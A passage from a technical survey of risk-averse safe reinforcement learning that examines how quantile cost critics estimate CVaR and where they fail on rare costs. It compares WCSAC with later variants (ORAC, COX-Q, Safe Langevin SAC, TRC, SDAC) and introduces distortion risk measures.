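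### Reading off the CVaR

With N fixed levels, the CVaR is the average of the top αN predictions, but αN is rarely a whole number. With 32 levels and α = 0.1 it is 3.2, so the average should include the top three predictions at full weight and the fourth at a weight of 0.2. Any α below 1/32 returns the top prediction, so the critic gives the same CVaR for the worst 3% of outcomes as for the worst 1%.

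With an IQN, the program draws K levels at random between 1 − α and 1 and averages the predictions:

Γ(s, a, α) = (1/K) Σ q(s, a, uₖ)

The critic still trains on levels from the whole range. Only the CVaR estimate is restricted to the top. (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues worked with reward, for which the bad tail is the lower one, so their code draws levels from 0 to α.)

This estimate is noisy when the tail is uneven. In example B, where one episode in a hundred has a cost of 1,000, a perfect IQN with K = 32 and α = 0.1 would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 53. Evenly spaced levels within the tail would remove most of that noise without extra computation.

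The two conventions for α can cause confusion here too. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) first defines CVaR with α as the mass of the tail, but its formula for the quantile critic averages the quantiles at levels from α to 1. At α = 0.1, the definition covers the worst 10% of outcomes, while the formula covers the worst 90%.

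### Smoothing the loss

The quantile loss has a sharp corner at zero error. Its gradient stays the same size however close a prediction gets to its target, and Dabney, Rowland and colleagues suspected that this would hamper neural networks. Most implementations therefore use a Huber version, which replaces the absolute error |δ| with δ²/(2κ) for errors smaller than a threshold κ, usually 1, and with |δ| − κ/2 for larger errors. The asymmetric weights on over- and underestimates stay the same. On Atari, smoothing raised the median score from 199% to 211% of human performance.

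But the minimiser of the smoothed loss is no longer the quantile. Suppose the cost return is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and κ = 1. Every error is then in the squared region, and the prediction q for level u satisfies

u (1 − q)² = (1 − u) q².

At u = 0.1 and u = 0.9 this gives 0.25 and 0.75, but the true quantiles are 0.1 and 0.9. The smoothing pulls both ends towards the middle, so the critic underestimates the upper tail of a distribution like this one.

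In a single regression, the error is at most κ. This hardly matters if the critic works with costs in the hundreds. However, WCSAC converts an episodic budget of 25 to a discounted budget of 2.5, and an error of 1, the maximum when κ = 1, is large by comparison.

Bootstrapping can also compound the error. In *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) trace this to the standard algorithm treating the predicted values at the next state as if they were possible returns. This is a reasonable approximation for ordinary quantiles, but smoothed quantiles are already too close together, and using them as targets for another round of smoothing squeezes them further. Their remedy, called imputation, finds a set of sample returns whose smoothed quantiles match the predictions, and trains on those samples. It greatly reduced the error on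 a chain of 15 states in which the agent has a 5% chance at each step of going back to the start. The rewards were −1 and +1, about the size of κ, so the test shows the smoothing near its worst.

Yang and colleagues use the smoothed loss in WCSAC and set κ to 1 in their robot experiments. They acknowledge that the smoothing may bias the cost distribution and suggest imputation as a correction, but they leave the size of the bias and the value of the correction to future research. Imputation requires solving a small optimisation problem for every target, which slows training. Choosing κ to suit the scale of the costs is a simpler precaution. *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* (2024) proposes a generalised form of the loss for this kind of tuning.

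### Quantiles that cross

A true quantile function never decreases, but an ordinary network can predict a cost of 60 at level 0.85 and 50 at level 0.95. This is called quantile crossing, and it implies a negative probability for costs between 50 and 60. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that more than 80% of observations can have at least one crossing when each quantile is fitted separately.

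Quantile crossing can make the estimated CVaR lower at a cautious risk level than at a lenient one. If a critic predicts ten equally weighted quantiles, with 60 at the second-highest level and 50 at the highest, the estimated CVaR is 50 at α = 0.1 and 55 at α = 0.2. The mean cost of the worst tenth of outcomes cannot actually be lower than that of the worst fifth.

The usual fix is to sort the predictions. If the critic weights its levels equally, sorting never increases the summed quantile loss on any observed cost. In the example above, it lowers the loss by 1, the gap of 10 between the predictions times the gap of 0.1 between the levels. The PyTorch paper's objection that sorted values no longer minimise the original loss is therefore weak for such a critic.

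Sorting works less well for an IQN. The CVaR is an average of predictions sampled from the top α of levels, and an average does not depend on order. If the network predicts a high cost at a level just below 1 − α, sorting the sampled predictions won't add that cost to the average. The network itself has to rule out crossing. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this by predicting a starting value and a series of non-negative increments. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (2025) also builds the ordering into the network, and gives theoretical guarantees for using it in distributional reinforcement learning.

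### How rare an event the critic can represent

With N midpoint levels, the highest is 1 − 1/(2N), or 0.984 for N = 32. In example B the quantile function is 0 up to level 0.99, so a perfect fit with the plain loss predicts 0 at all 32 levels. The critic then predicts a mean cost of 0 and a CVaR of 0 for every α. A mean-cost critic, which does not model the tail, would still predict a mean of 10.

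More levels solve the problem for this example, though not smoothly:

| Levels | Highest level | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.984 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 0.990 | 20 | 196 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 0.998 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True values | | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

With 51 levels, the top level just reaches the disaster. That level carries 1/51 of the probability, while the disaster's true probability is 1/100, so the estimated mean is about twice the true value. In general, an event with probability p appears only if the critic has more than 1/(2p) levels, so a one-in-a-thousand event needs more than 500. A critic with few levels does well on more common events. In example A, 32 levels give a mean of 9.4 and a CVaR of 94 at α = 0.1, against true values of 10 and 100. The Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 63.

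Rowland and colleagues use the same effect to show that a quantile critic can choose the wrong action. Their example uses reward, but it also applies to cost. One action has a cost of 1 with probability 1/(4N) and 0 otherwise, and the other always has a cost of 1/(8N). The first has twice the average cost, but a critic with N quantile levels predicts zero cost for it, so an agent trying to avoid cost would pick it.

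*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that the CVaR error is never more than e/√α, where e is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles over all levels. Accurate quantiles therefore imply an accurate CVaR, but an error confined to the tail affects e much less than it affects the CVaR. In example B, the critic that predicts zero everywhere is exactly right at 99% of levels, and its e is 100. At α = 0.01 the bound is 1,000, which equals the critic's actual CVaR error.

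**Huber smoothing** changes the result only slightly. For misses smaller than κ, the loss is quadratic and its gradient grows with the size of the miss, so the top prediction in example B is no longer exactly zero. Beyond κ, the gradient stops growing. With 32 levels and κ = 1, the top prediction rises to 0.64 and the predicted mean to 0.045, while the true mean is 10. With a larger κ, the predictions would reflect more of the disaster's cost but would be less like quantiles.

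**Sampled levels** remove the hard limit. An IQN sometimes trains on levels above 0.99, and when α is 0.01 it samples only those levels to estimate the CVaR. But with eight random levels per update, only about 8% of updates include one above 0.99. The network must also learn a jump from 0 to 1,000 at that point, and the fastest of its 64 cosines falls from peak to trough over 0.016, which is wider than the whole tail. Later layers can sharpen the jump, but they may just as easily smooth it out.

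Bootstrapping can make the limit of fixed levels much worse. Suppose each of ten steps carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs 100 and ends the episode. The overall chance of an accident is 9.6%, so a critic with 32 levels trained on complete episodes would predict a cost of 100 at its top three levels. With bootstrapping, the critic starts from the last step, where the chance is 1%, and predicts zero at every level. One step earlier, the target combines another 1% chance of an accident with that prediction of zero, so the critic predicts zero again, and this repeats back to the first step. A perfect IQN would still capture the risk, because random levels represent the next state's whole distribution on average.

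Rowland and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is unavoidable in general. Unlike the mean and variance together, no finite set of quantiles has exact Bellman equations, because the quantiles at the next state don't determine the current ones. They also show that the error averaged over all quantiles shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it allows an average error of about 300 at 200 levels, though returns can only range from −100 to 100. In some cases they construct, the error at one particular level never goes away, however many levels there are. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) adds that heavier tails may slow the improvement from extra levels.

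An older design called C51 fixes a grid of possible values and learns the probability of each. Rowland and colleagues show that it learns the mean exactly if the grid covers the full range. Such a critic would keep the 1% in example B. It tends to overestimate the variance because, when a value falls between two grid points, it splits that value's probability between them. That seems a reasonable trade-off for safety costs with a known maximum, but the main line of work on WCSAC continued with IQN.

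### WCSAC with an implicit quantile network

Yang and colleagues replace the Gaussian critic's two cost networks with one IQN and keep the rest of the training loop. The policy and the safety multiplier use the sampled CVaR instead of the closed form. At α = 1, this version constrains the mean, as SAC-Lagrangian does, but estimates it by averaging quantiles.

They compared the two critics on SpyGame, in which a spy goes on a series of missions. On each one the spy chooses a boldness a between 0 and 1. The cost, which represents traces left behind, is a random number between 0.5a and 1.5a. The reward is also random and is higher on average for bolder choices. There are two variants:

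- In Spy-Unimodal every spy completes 100 missions. The distribution of total cost has one hump and is close to Gaussian. The budget is 25.
- In Spy-Bimodal a spy must retire after five missions unless the average reward so far exceeds 0.15. Those who retire early have a very low total cost, which gives the distribution a second hump. The budget is 15.

The researchers trained small networks for 30,000 steps and ran each final policy for 10,000 episodes. At α = 1, both critics came close to the budget in both variants. At α = 0.1, both kept the CVaR within budget in Spy-Unimodal, where the IQN came closer to the limit and the Gaussian was more cautious than necessary. In Spy-Bimodal, the IQN stayed within budget at every α tested, while the Gaussian did so only for α between 0.7 and 1 and exceeded the budget by more as α fell. At low α, however, the IQN's policies stayed further below the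 budget than necessary, especially in Spy-Bimodal, and so gave up reward.

The Spy-Unimodal result is a weak test. If a spy always chooses a = 0.25, the mean total cost is 25 with a standard deviation of only 0.72, and the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 26.3, so a spy can satisfy the stricter constraint by being about 5% less bold.

The critics perform very differently on Spy-Bimodal, but the Gaussian critic's shape probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Yang and colleagues attribute its failure to underestimating the CVaR of a two-humped distribution. For two narrow humps, the closed form at α = 0.1 underestimates the CVaR only if the high-cost hump holds less than about a quarter of the probability. In this game that hump holds most of it, since even the most timid spy, with a = 0, has a 77.5% chance of passing the check after five missions, and bolder spies have a better chance. At the start of the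 game, a Gaussian critic with the correct mean and variance would therefore overestimate the CVaR and err towards caution, so the predicted mean or variance was probably wrong as well. An error in the variance is plausible because training on single next states can shrink it.

### What happened to the safety multiplier

The same doubt arises in the robot tasks. In two of them, PointGoal1 and CarButton1, the Gaussian version's multiplier shrank early. Yang and colleagues think this happened because the algorithm wrongly treated an unsafe policy as safe. The IQN version's multiplier swung widely early in training, then settled once the policy was within budget. In a simpler task with one fixed hazard, the two multipliers behaved alike.

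Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the IQN did better because quantile regression improves exploration and avoids overfitting.

The IQN succeeded and the Gaussian version failed even at α = 1, where both versions constrain the mean. At least some of the IQN's advantage must therefore have come from a better estimate of average cost, or from another effect of the quantile loss on training.

Keswani and colleagues also use an IQN for cost, but they update the multiplier from the measured CVaR of recent episodes instead of the critic's estimate. The multiplier therefore keeps rising as long as that CVaR exceeds the budget, even if the critic underestimates cost. The policy still depends on the critic to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. If the critic predicts zero cost for every action, as the 32-level critic would in example B, even a very large multiplier won't steer the policy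 toward safer actions.

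## Later variants: exploration, ensembles and trust regions

An agent that underestimates an action's cost will take the action and gather data on it, but one that overestimates the cost will avoid the action and never gather the data that would correct the estimate. A tail constraint makes overestimates more harmful, because fewer policies satisfy a limit on CVaR than the same limit on the mean. Later variants of WCSAC try to keep early overestimates from leaving the agent stuck with an overly cautious policy. Some change how the agent explores, while others change the critics or the safety multiplier. Other work drops the multiplier and limits how far each update can move the policy. Most variants beat WCSAC in their own experiments, but the ablations, which remove or vary one component at a time, suggest that better value estimates matter more than better exploration.

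### A maze where caution fails

McCarthy and colleagues show the problem in GuardedMaze, a gridworld with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the agent cannot observe the guard. The budget is 5 and α is 0.05. The short route's mean cost is 4.7 if the guard appears in 15% of episodes and 3.8 if it appears in 10%. Both means are within budget, but the worst 5% of episodes all cost 20, so only the long route satisfies the tail constraint.

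They trained SAC-Lagrangian, WCSAC and their own algorithm, optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), with ten random seeds each. The table shows how many runs settled on the long route.

| Guard probability | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 3 | 8 |

SAC-Lagrangian took the short route every time, as expected of a method that constrains mean cost. WCSAC's failed runs took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues reason that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and so explored it too little, but they infer this from the agent's behaviour, not the critic's predictions.

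They also report that ORAC found the long route sooner. With a guard probability of 15%, it took 230,000 steps on average, against 308,000 for WCSAC. But these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps, so the six successful WCSAC runs must have averaged about 180,000. ORAC was therefore more reliable in that setting, but not faster. With a guard probability of 10%, ORAC's successful runs were also faster, averaging about 204,000 steps against 250,000 for WCSAC.

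### Optimism about what the agent does not know

ORAC adds a second policy to WCSAC that only collects data. Before each action, the program does the following:

1. It takes the current policy's action distribution, which is a Gaussian.
2. It computes an upper bound on reward: the average of the two reward critics' predictions plus 3 or 4 times their standard deviation. (SAC's usual choice, the smaller of the two predictions, is the average minus one standard deviation.)
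3. It computes a lower bound on CVaR from several cost critics, which train on the same data but start from different weights. At each quantile level, it takes the average of their predictions minus 1 or 2 standard deviations. It then averages these values over the worst fraction α.
4. It adjusts the safety multiplier for this one action, lowering it by the amount that the CVaR bound falls below the budget, or raising it by the amount of any excess.
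5. It shifts the mean of the Gaussian in the direction that most increases the reward bound minus the weighted cost bound, and draws the action from the shifted distribution.

In the maze, ORAC has two cost critics and subtracts 2 standard deviations from their average. Suppose they predict costs of 4 and 8 for the long route. The average, 6, is over budget, but the standard deviation is 2, so the lower bound is 2 and the agent has a reason to try the route. As data accumulate and both critics approach 4, so does the bound. For the short route, once both critics have learned about the guard, they both predict a CVaR of 20, and the bound stays at 20. ORAC is therefore optimistic where its cost estimates are uncertain but still averse to randomness in the environment. This works only if the critics disagree where they lack data, because when they make the same error, subtracting the standard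 deviation doesn't lower the bound.

A parameter δ limits the shift and falls from 4 to 0 over training. McCarthy and colleagues describe it as a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. However, their printed formula moves the mean by δ standard deviations, so δ = 4 gives a divergence of 8. The version for reward-only learning that they adapted uses √(2δ) instead of δ.

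Outside the maze, the gains are small. McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC and ORAC on two navigation tasks for 5 million steps, with ten seeds, five cost critics for each algorithm and a budget of 10 over 400-step episodes. They then measured the reward and the CVaR of episodic cost at the α used in training:

| Task | α | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
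| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Every gap between ORAC and WCSAC is smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. The ablations, mostly run with four seeds on PointButton1 at α = 0.5, don't strengthen the case for ORAC. It had a lower CVaR than WCSAC with two, five or eight cost critics, but a higher one with three. It met the budget at its chosen settings, but at only one of the seven alternatives.

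A change to the baseline made more difference than the exploration did. For these tasks, McCarthy and colleagues replaced WCSAC's average of IQN quantiles with the older formula for CVaR that uses a trial threshold ν, which they argue is easier to optimise. The policy and critics take ν as an input, and a separate search finds a good value. With five seeds and α = 0.5, this lowered the CVaR from 14.3 to 9.0 on PointGoal1 and from 25.8 to 13.0 on PointButton1, while reward fell by 1.0 and 1.6 respectively. The same change failed in the maze under all conditions, so they kept WCSAC's original estimate there.

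ORAC did better in CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent controls a building's temperature and must prepare for random power cuts by charging a battery. At α = 0.05 and with ten seeds, its reward was −1,299, against −1,418 for WCSAC. Their CVaRs were almost the same, 703 and 700, both within the budget of 720. During power cuts, the building was outside its comfort range 65% of the time with ORAC and 70% with WCSAC.

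### Limiting the cost of exploration

ORAC does not limit the costs the agent incurs while exploring. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* adds such a limit in COX-Q, an algorithm that uses the same kind of optimistic bounds. If the predicted cost is within budget, COX-Q explores in the direction that raises reward. If the predicted cost is over budget, COX-Q starts from the direction that raises reward minus λ times cost. If that direction would increase cost or decrease reward, COX-Q replaces it with the nearest one that does neither.

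Suppose a robot is over budget and λ is 1. More throttle raises reward at a rate of 4 and cost at a rate of 2. More steering raises reward at a rate of 1 and does not affect cost. Following the weighted sum would add two parts throttle to one part steering, which would increase the cost further. If the policy is equally random in both controls, COX-Q drops the throttle increase and keeps the steering increase.

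COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. If the shift would raise the predicted mean cost, COX-Q stops it where that cost reaches the budget, or skips it if the cost is already over budget. Another rule is meant to reduce the maximum shift when the average recent training cost exceeds the budget, but the printed formula has the sign reversed. Both limits use mean cost, so COX-Q controls the average cost during training but not its tail.

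COX-Q's other new component is the truncated quantile critic, which addresses underestimated cost. As in WCSAC, the policy drifts towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier steps. COX-Q pools the quantiles from five cost critics, sorts them and drops the lowest before training on the rest. It drops the highest quantiles for reward, where the risk is overestimation.

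In example A, where a tenth of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, dropping the lowest fifth of the quantiles would raise the predicted chance of a bad episode from 10% to 12.5%. But truncation cannot restore a missing tail. If every critic predicts zero at every quantile level for example B, the remaining quantiles are still zero after truncation.

COX-Q truncates the cost quantiles only in the velocity tasks. In navigation, where costs and large rewards are rare, too much truncation can hinder learning, so COX-Q pools the quantiles without dropping any. It then trains the policy on the CVaR of roughly the worst half of outcomes, as in WCSAC. Like ORAC, COX-Q adds a quadratic penalty to the actor loss when predicted cost is too high.

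The experiments covered four velocity tasks and five navigation tasks, with ten seeds each. In the velocity tasks, COX-Q soon reached a test cost near zero and kept its training cost near or below the budget. The main text gives this budget as 5, but the appendix gives it as 25. In the navigation tasks, which had a budget of 10, COX-Q matched or exceeded the other methods' reward, with the largest gains on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1.

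In an ablation separating the critics from the exploration, the critics alone accounted for most of the gain in reward. In the velocity tasks, optimistic exploration raised the cost incurred during training, but COX-Q's limits kept it within budget. In navigation, the critics did about as well alone as with ORAC's or COX-Q's exploration. Reward and cost rarely conflicted there (in under 10% of the first 200,000 steps), so COX-Q had little to correct.

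In those navigation tasks, the critics underestimated cost early in training, so the agent exceeded its budget. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the maze result to the opposite error. Optimistic exploration makes sense when the critic overestimates the cost of a safe route, but it can't be expected to help when the critic underestimates cost because its training data contain too few costly transitions. The COX-Q paper identifies underestimated cost as the main bottleneck in tasks where costs are rare, and suggests replaying informative transitions more often.

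COX-Q's exploration looked more useful in SMARTS, a driving simulator. With truncated critics for both, agents trained with COX-Q's exploration had 12 collisions in 2,000 test episodes at an intersection and 21 at a T-junction, compared with 18 and 28 for agents trained with ORAC's. When overtaking, both had just under 100 collisions, but the ORAC version ran out of time in 887 episodes and the COX-Q version in none. ORAC's exploration also caused about two to three times as many unsafe events during training. CAL, which uses a conservative estimate of mean cost, had slightly fewer of these events than COX-Q in two scenarios and a third fewer in the other. Each method had only one training run, so a second could easily change the order of the collision counts.

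### Noisy reward critics and a measured multiplier

Safe Langevin SAC changes how the reward critics learn and leaves the exploring policy unchanged. Keswani and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which adds a little random noise to every update of the critics' weights. The noise is meant to keep the critics from becoming identical and to move them away from solutions that generalise poorly.

The algorithm has three pairs of reward critics and averages the smaller prediction from each pair. When Keswani and colleagues instead used the smallest of all six predictions, the agent failed to learn on the Walker2d velocity task. They blame excessive pessimism, so underestimating reward can leave an agent stuck, much as overestimating cost can.

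The cost critic is a single IQN trained without noise. Adding noise made its training less stable, and on Walker2d the policy was no longer consistently safe. Keswani and colleagues suggest that the noise interferes with learning the upper quantiles accurately.

The safety multiplier depends on the costs of recent episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (CVaR of recent episodic costs − d))

Here η is a learning rate. The formula compares undiscounted costs with the original budget, so updating the multiplier doesn't require the approximate discounted budget used in WCSAC. Keswani and colleagues prove that the multiplier never rises more slowly than one driven by the mean of the same costs, because CVaR is never below the mean. How much faster it rises depends on α, which is 0.5 in their main experiments. In example A, the worst half of episodes has an average cost of 20, so with a budget of 25 the multiplier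 would fall even though a tenth of episodes have a cost of 100.

The experiments covered six velocity tasks and four navigation tasks, with five seeds and a cost budget of 25. Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven of the ten tasks, counting one tie with WCSAC, and the highest reward on four. On the Walker2d task, its mean cost was 5.1, against 29.1 for WCSAC. WCSAC had lower costs on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 but earned only about half the reward. No method met the budget of 0.1 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The tables give only mean episodic cost, so they show that the policies were safer on average but not whether they met the tail constraint.

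The ablations support the noisy updates, since ordinary training of the reward critics gave lower rewards and more variable costs. A single pair of critics still performed well, and using more than three pairs added little. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced average cost with little loss of reward. No ablation restored WCSAC's critic-based multiplier update, so the new update's contribution to the lower costs is unknown. The full algorithm took about 5% longer to train than WCSAC.

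### Trust regions in place of a multiplier

Researchers have also combined distributional cost critics with other base algorithms. Conservative distributional MPO builds on maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, and WCMASAC (2026) extends WCSAC to several agents. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023) changes how the policy meets its constraint. In Kim and Oh's experiments, WCSAC often learned to avoid cost by accomplishing very little, much as it did in the maze. They attribute this to the multiplier, which rises rapidly if the policy violates its constraint early in training and then makes the policy too cautious.

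TRC solves a new constrained problem at each update, without carrying over a multiplier from the previous one. It searches the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one, for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted CVaR is within budget. If no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the budget, TRC ignores reward for that update and only lowers the CVaR.

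To solve this problem, TRC has to predict the CVaR of a new policy π′ before running it. It starts from J_C and J_S, the expected cost return and expected squared cost return of the current policy π from the start of an episode. It also uses two advantages. A_C(s, a) is the extra cost the agent can expect from taking action a in state s instead of following π, and A_S(s, a) is the same for squared cost. The predictions for π′ are

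J_C(π′) ≈ J_C + E[(π′(a | s) / π(a | s)) A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

J_S(π′) ≈ J_S + E[(π′(a | s) / π(a | s)) A_S(s, a)] / (1 − γ²)

The expectations are over states and actions from the current policy, with later states counting for less. The ratio gives more weight to actions that π′ would take more often. Putting both predictions into the Gaussian formula gives the surrogate for CVaR:

J_C(π′) + k(α) √(J_S(π′) − J_C(π′)²)

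Suppose an episode is a single decision between a safe action that costs 0 and a risky one that costs 10, and the current policy takes the risky one 10% of the time. Then J_C is 1 and J_S is 10, so the Gaussian estimate of CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1 + 1.76 × 3, or about 6.3. Suppose a new policy would take the risky action 20% of the time. The current policy's cost advantages are 9 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one. Weighted by the new probabilities, they average 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, so the predicted J_C is 2. The same calculation with squared costs gives a J_S of 20. The surrogate, which is computed without running the new policy, rises to 2 + 1.76 × 4, or about 9.0.

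The predictions of J_C and J_S are exact when there is only one decision, but approximate over many steps because a new policy also visits different states. Kim and Oh prove that the CVaR of π′ is at most the surrogate plus an error term proportional to the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Keeping this term would force very small updates, so TRC drops it and instead limits the average KL divergence between the policies. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover TRC as implemented.

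The proof also assumes that the Gaussian formula gives the true CVaR, so the bound gives no protection where the formula underestimates it, as in example A at α = 0.1. A later paper by the same group calls the expression a mean-std constraint, which is a more accurate name.

TRC's loss for its squared-cost critic can also make it underestimate the variance. Like WCSAC's variance loss, it compares the square roots of predictions and targets. If the targets come from complete episodes of example A, their square roots are 0 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. The network learns the average of these roots, 10, and so predicts a squared cost of 100 instead of 1,000. Since 100 is also the square of the mean cost, the predicted variance is zero. TRC's targets are close to this case because they mix predictions with long stretches of real cost. Its off-policy successor avoids the problem by training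 the same network with ordinary squared error.

Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym goal tasks with five seeds, α = 0.125 and a limit of 0.025 violations per step. TRC's CVaR of violations was 0.017 for Point, 0.016 for Car and 0.019 for Doggo. WCSAC exceeded the limit for Point (0.167) and Car (0.067) but not for Doggo (0.009).

Kim and Oh calculated these CVaRs from the mean and variance with the Gaussian formula, rather than by averaging the worst episodes, so the evaluation, like the method, can misjudge the tail when costs are not Gaussian. We can partly check the results because the CVaR of a nonnegative cost cannot exceed its mean divided by α. From the reported means, this upper bound is about 0.024 for Point and 0.016 for Car, so both should be within the limit whatever the shape of the distribution. The bound for Doggo is about 0.032, so its result is less certain.

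The trained policies were also run on a real wheeled robot, Jackal, for ten episodes each. TRC had no collisions, while constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a trust-region method that limits mean cost, had four. WCSAC had no violations but earned a negative reward. The worst eighth of ten episodes is little more than one episode, so the trial provides little evidence about the tail.

### Old data and several constraints

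TRC learns only from fresh episodes, which makes it slow on complex robots. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* adapts the surrogate to data from a replay buffer. The method still estimates J_C and J_S from recent episodes, but it takes the states and actions for the advantage terms from the buffer and divides by the probability that the older policy gave each action. The error bound depends on the difference between the new and current policies multiplied by the difference between the new and older ones, so old data are less of a problem when each update is small. The trust region also shrinks as the current policy moves away from those that filled the buffer.

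Without the correction, the original TRC had more violations when Kim and Oh trained it on old data as if they were fresh. On the Point goal task, raising the batch size from 2,000 to 10,000 steps also cut total violations during training from about 85,000 to 28,000, although reward fell from 17.1 to 14.6.

They also compared α = 0.125 with α = 1, which limits the mean, using five seeds. The tail constraint led to fewer violations during training on HalfCheetah and on the Point and Car goal tasks, but about the same number on Walker2d and Doggo. Scores were generally similar, except on HalfCheetah, where the mean constraint scored higher. Both versions outscored the other methods and had fewer violations in total. Much of the improvement over TRC must therefore come from reusing data.

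*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extends the approach to robots that must satisfy several constraints at once, such as avoiding collisions, saving energy and keeping their balance. Its algorithm, safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), limits each cost's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. With several constraints, it is more likely that no policy in the trust region satisfies them all. An earlier method handled this by choosing one violated constraint and reducing its cost. SDAC instead looks for the smallest policy change that reduces every violated cost without pushing the others over their limits. It also rescales the constraints so that one with large gradients does not dominate the update.

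Kim and colleagues prove that this recovery step satisfies all constraints after finitely many updates if the trust region is small enough and the constraints are convex in the policy's parameters. Neural-network policies don't generally meet the convexity condition.

SDAC replaces the Gaussian critics with quantile critics and trains them on targets that combine one-step, two-step and longer predictions. This should help with rare accidents, which one-step bootstrapping can erase from a critic with few quantile levels. Longer targets include accidents from several steps ahead, so the combined risk can be large enough for the critic to represent. But SDAC's constraint uses only the mean and standard deviation of the predicted distribution, so it discards the shape that the quantiles captured.

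In locomotion tasks with several constraints, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method to satisfy them all. In Safety Gym, with one constraint, it had 1.78 times fewer violations.

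## Distortion risk measures in place of CVaR

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the worst fraction α and no weight to the rest. A distortion risk measure lets the designer choose how the weight grows with cost, so a constraint can respond to ordinary bad episodes and still give disasters the most weight. A quantile cost critic can compute any of these measures from the same predictions. There is little evidence that they work better than CVaR, and the clearest comparison comes from agents with no cost constraint.

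### Distorting the probabilities

For a cost C of zero or more, a distortion risk measure is

ρ(C) = ∫ g(P(C > x)) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity

The distortion function g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. The integral divides the cost into thin layers. An episode includes the layer at height x if its cost exceeds x, which happens with probability P(C > x). Integrating these probabilities over x gives the mean cost. A distortion measure applies g to each probability before integrating.

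In example A, every layer up to 100 has probability 0.1, so the value is 100 · g(0.1). In example B, the value is 1,000 · g(0.01).

| Measure | g(p) | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | p | 10 | 10 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 for p up to 0.1, then 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | p/0.1, capped at 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Wang transform, shift 0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + 0.75) | 30 | 57 |
| Square root | √p | 32 | 100 |
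| Dual power, exponent 4 | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 34 | 39 |

The Wang transform comes from insurance pricing. It converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve, shifts it by a fixed amount and converts it back. The square root is a power distortion, which has the form pᵇ with b between 0 and 1.

CVaR at α = 0.1 gives A and B the same value because its g is a straight line through zero for probabilities up to 0.1, so a tenfold drop in probability exactly cancels a tenfold rise in cost. The Wang transform and the square root are curved all the way down to zero, so the same expected cost counts for more when it is concentrated in rarer episodes. The dual power is nearly straight close to zero, so it gives A and B almost the same value.

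CVaR also does not reflect improvements outside its tail. Suppose half of all episodes cost 20 and the rest cost nothing, and training reduces the share of costly episodes from half to a fifth. CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at 20, while the Wang value falls from about 15 to 9 and the square-root value from 14 to 9.

### The same measure as weights on quantiles

We can also write a distortion measure as a weighted average of quantiles:

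ρ(C) = ∫ F⁻¹(u) σ(u) du, with σ(u) = g′(1 − u) and u running from 0 to 1

The total weight on the worst fraction p of outcomes is then g(p). CVaR at α = 0.1 puts all its weight on the worst tenth. The Wang transform with shift 0.75 puts 30% there and the square root puts 32%, but on the worst hundredth the square root puts 10% and the Wang transform only 6%.

If σ never decreases as u rises, ρ is a spectral risk measure and σ is its spectrum. McCarthy and colleagues write the CVaR constraint this way, with a spectrum that is zero up to level 1 − α and constant above it. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) lists several others, including a mixture of the mean and CVaR, which keeps some weight on ordinary episodes. Its spectra apply to reward, so they never increase as u rises and put the most weight on the lowest quantiles.

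The name "power distortion" is ambiguous. Here it means the distortion that Moghimi and Ku call "proportional hazard", whose weight grows without limit near level 1. Some papers use "power" for the dual power distortion, whose weight near level 1 never exceeds its exponent.

### Coherence

A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one policy costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
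- Adding a fixed cost to every episode raises the risk by that amount.
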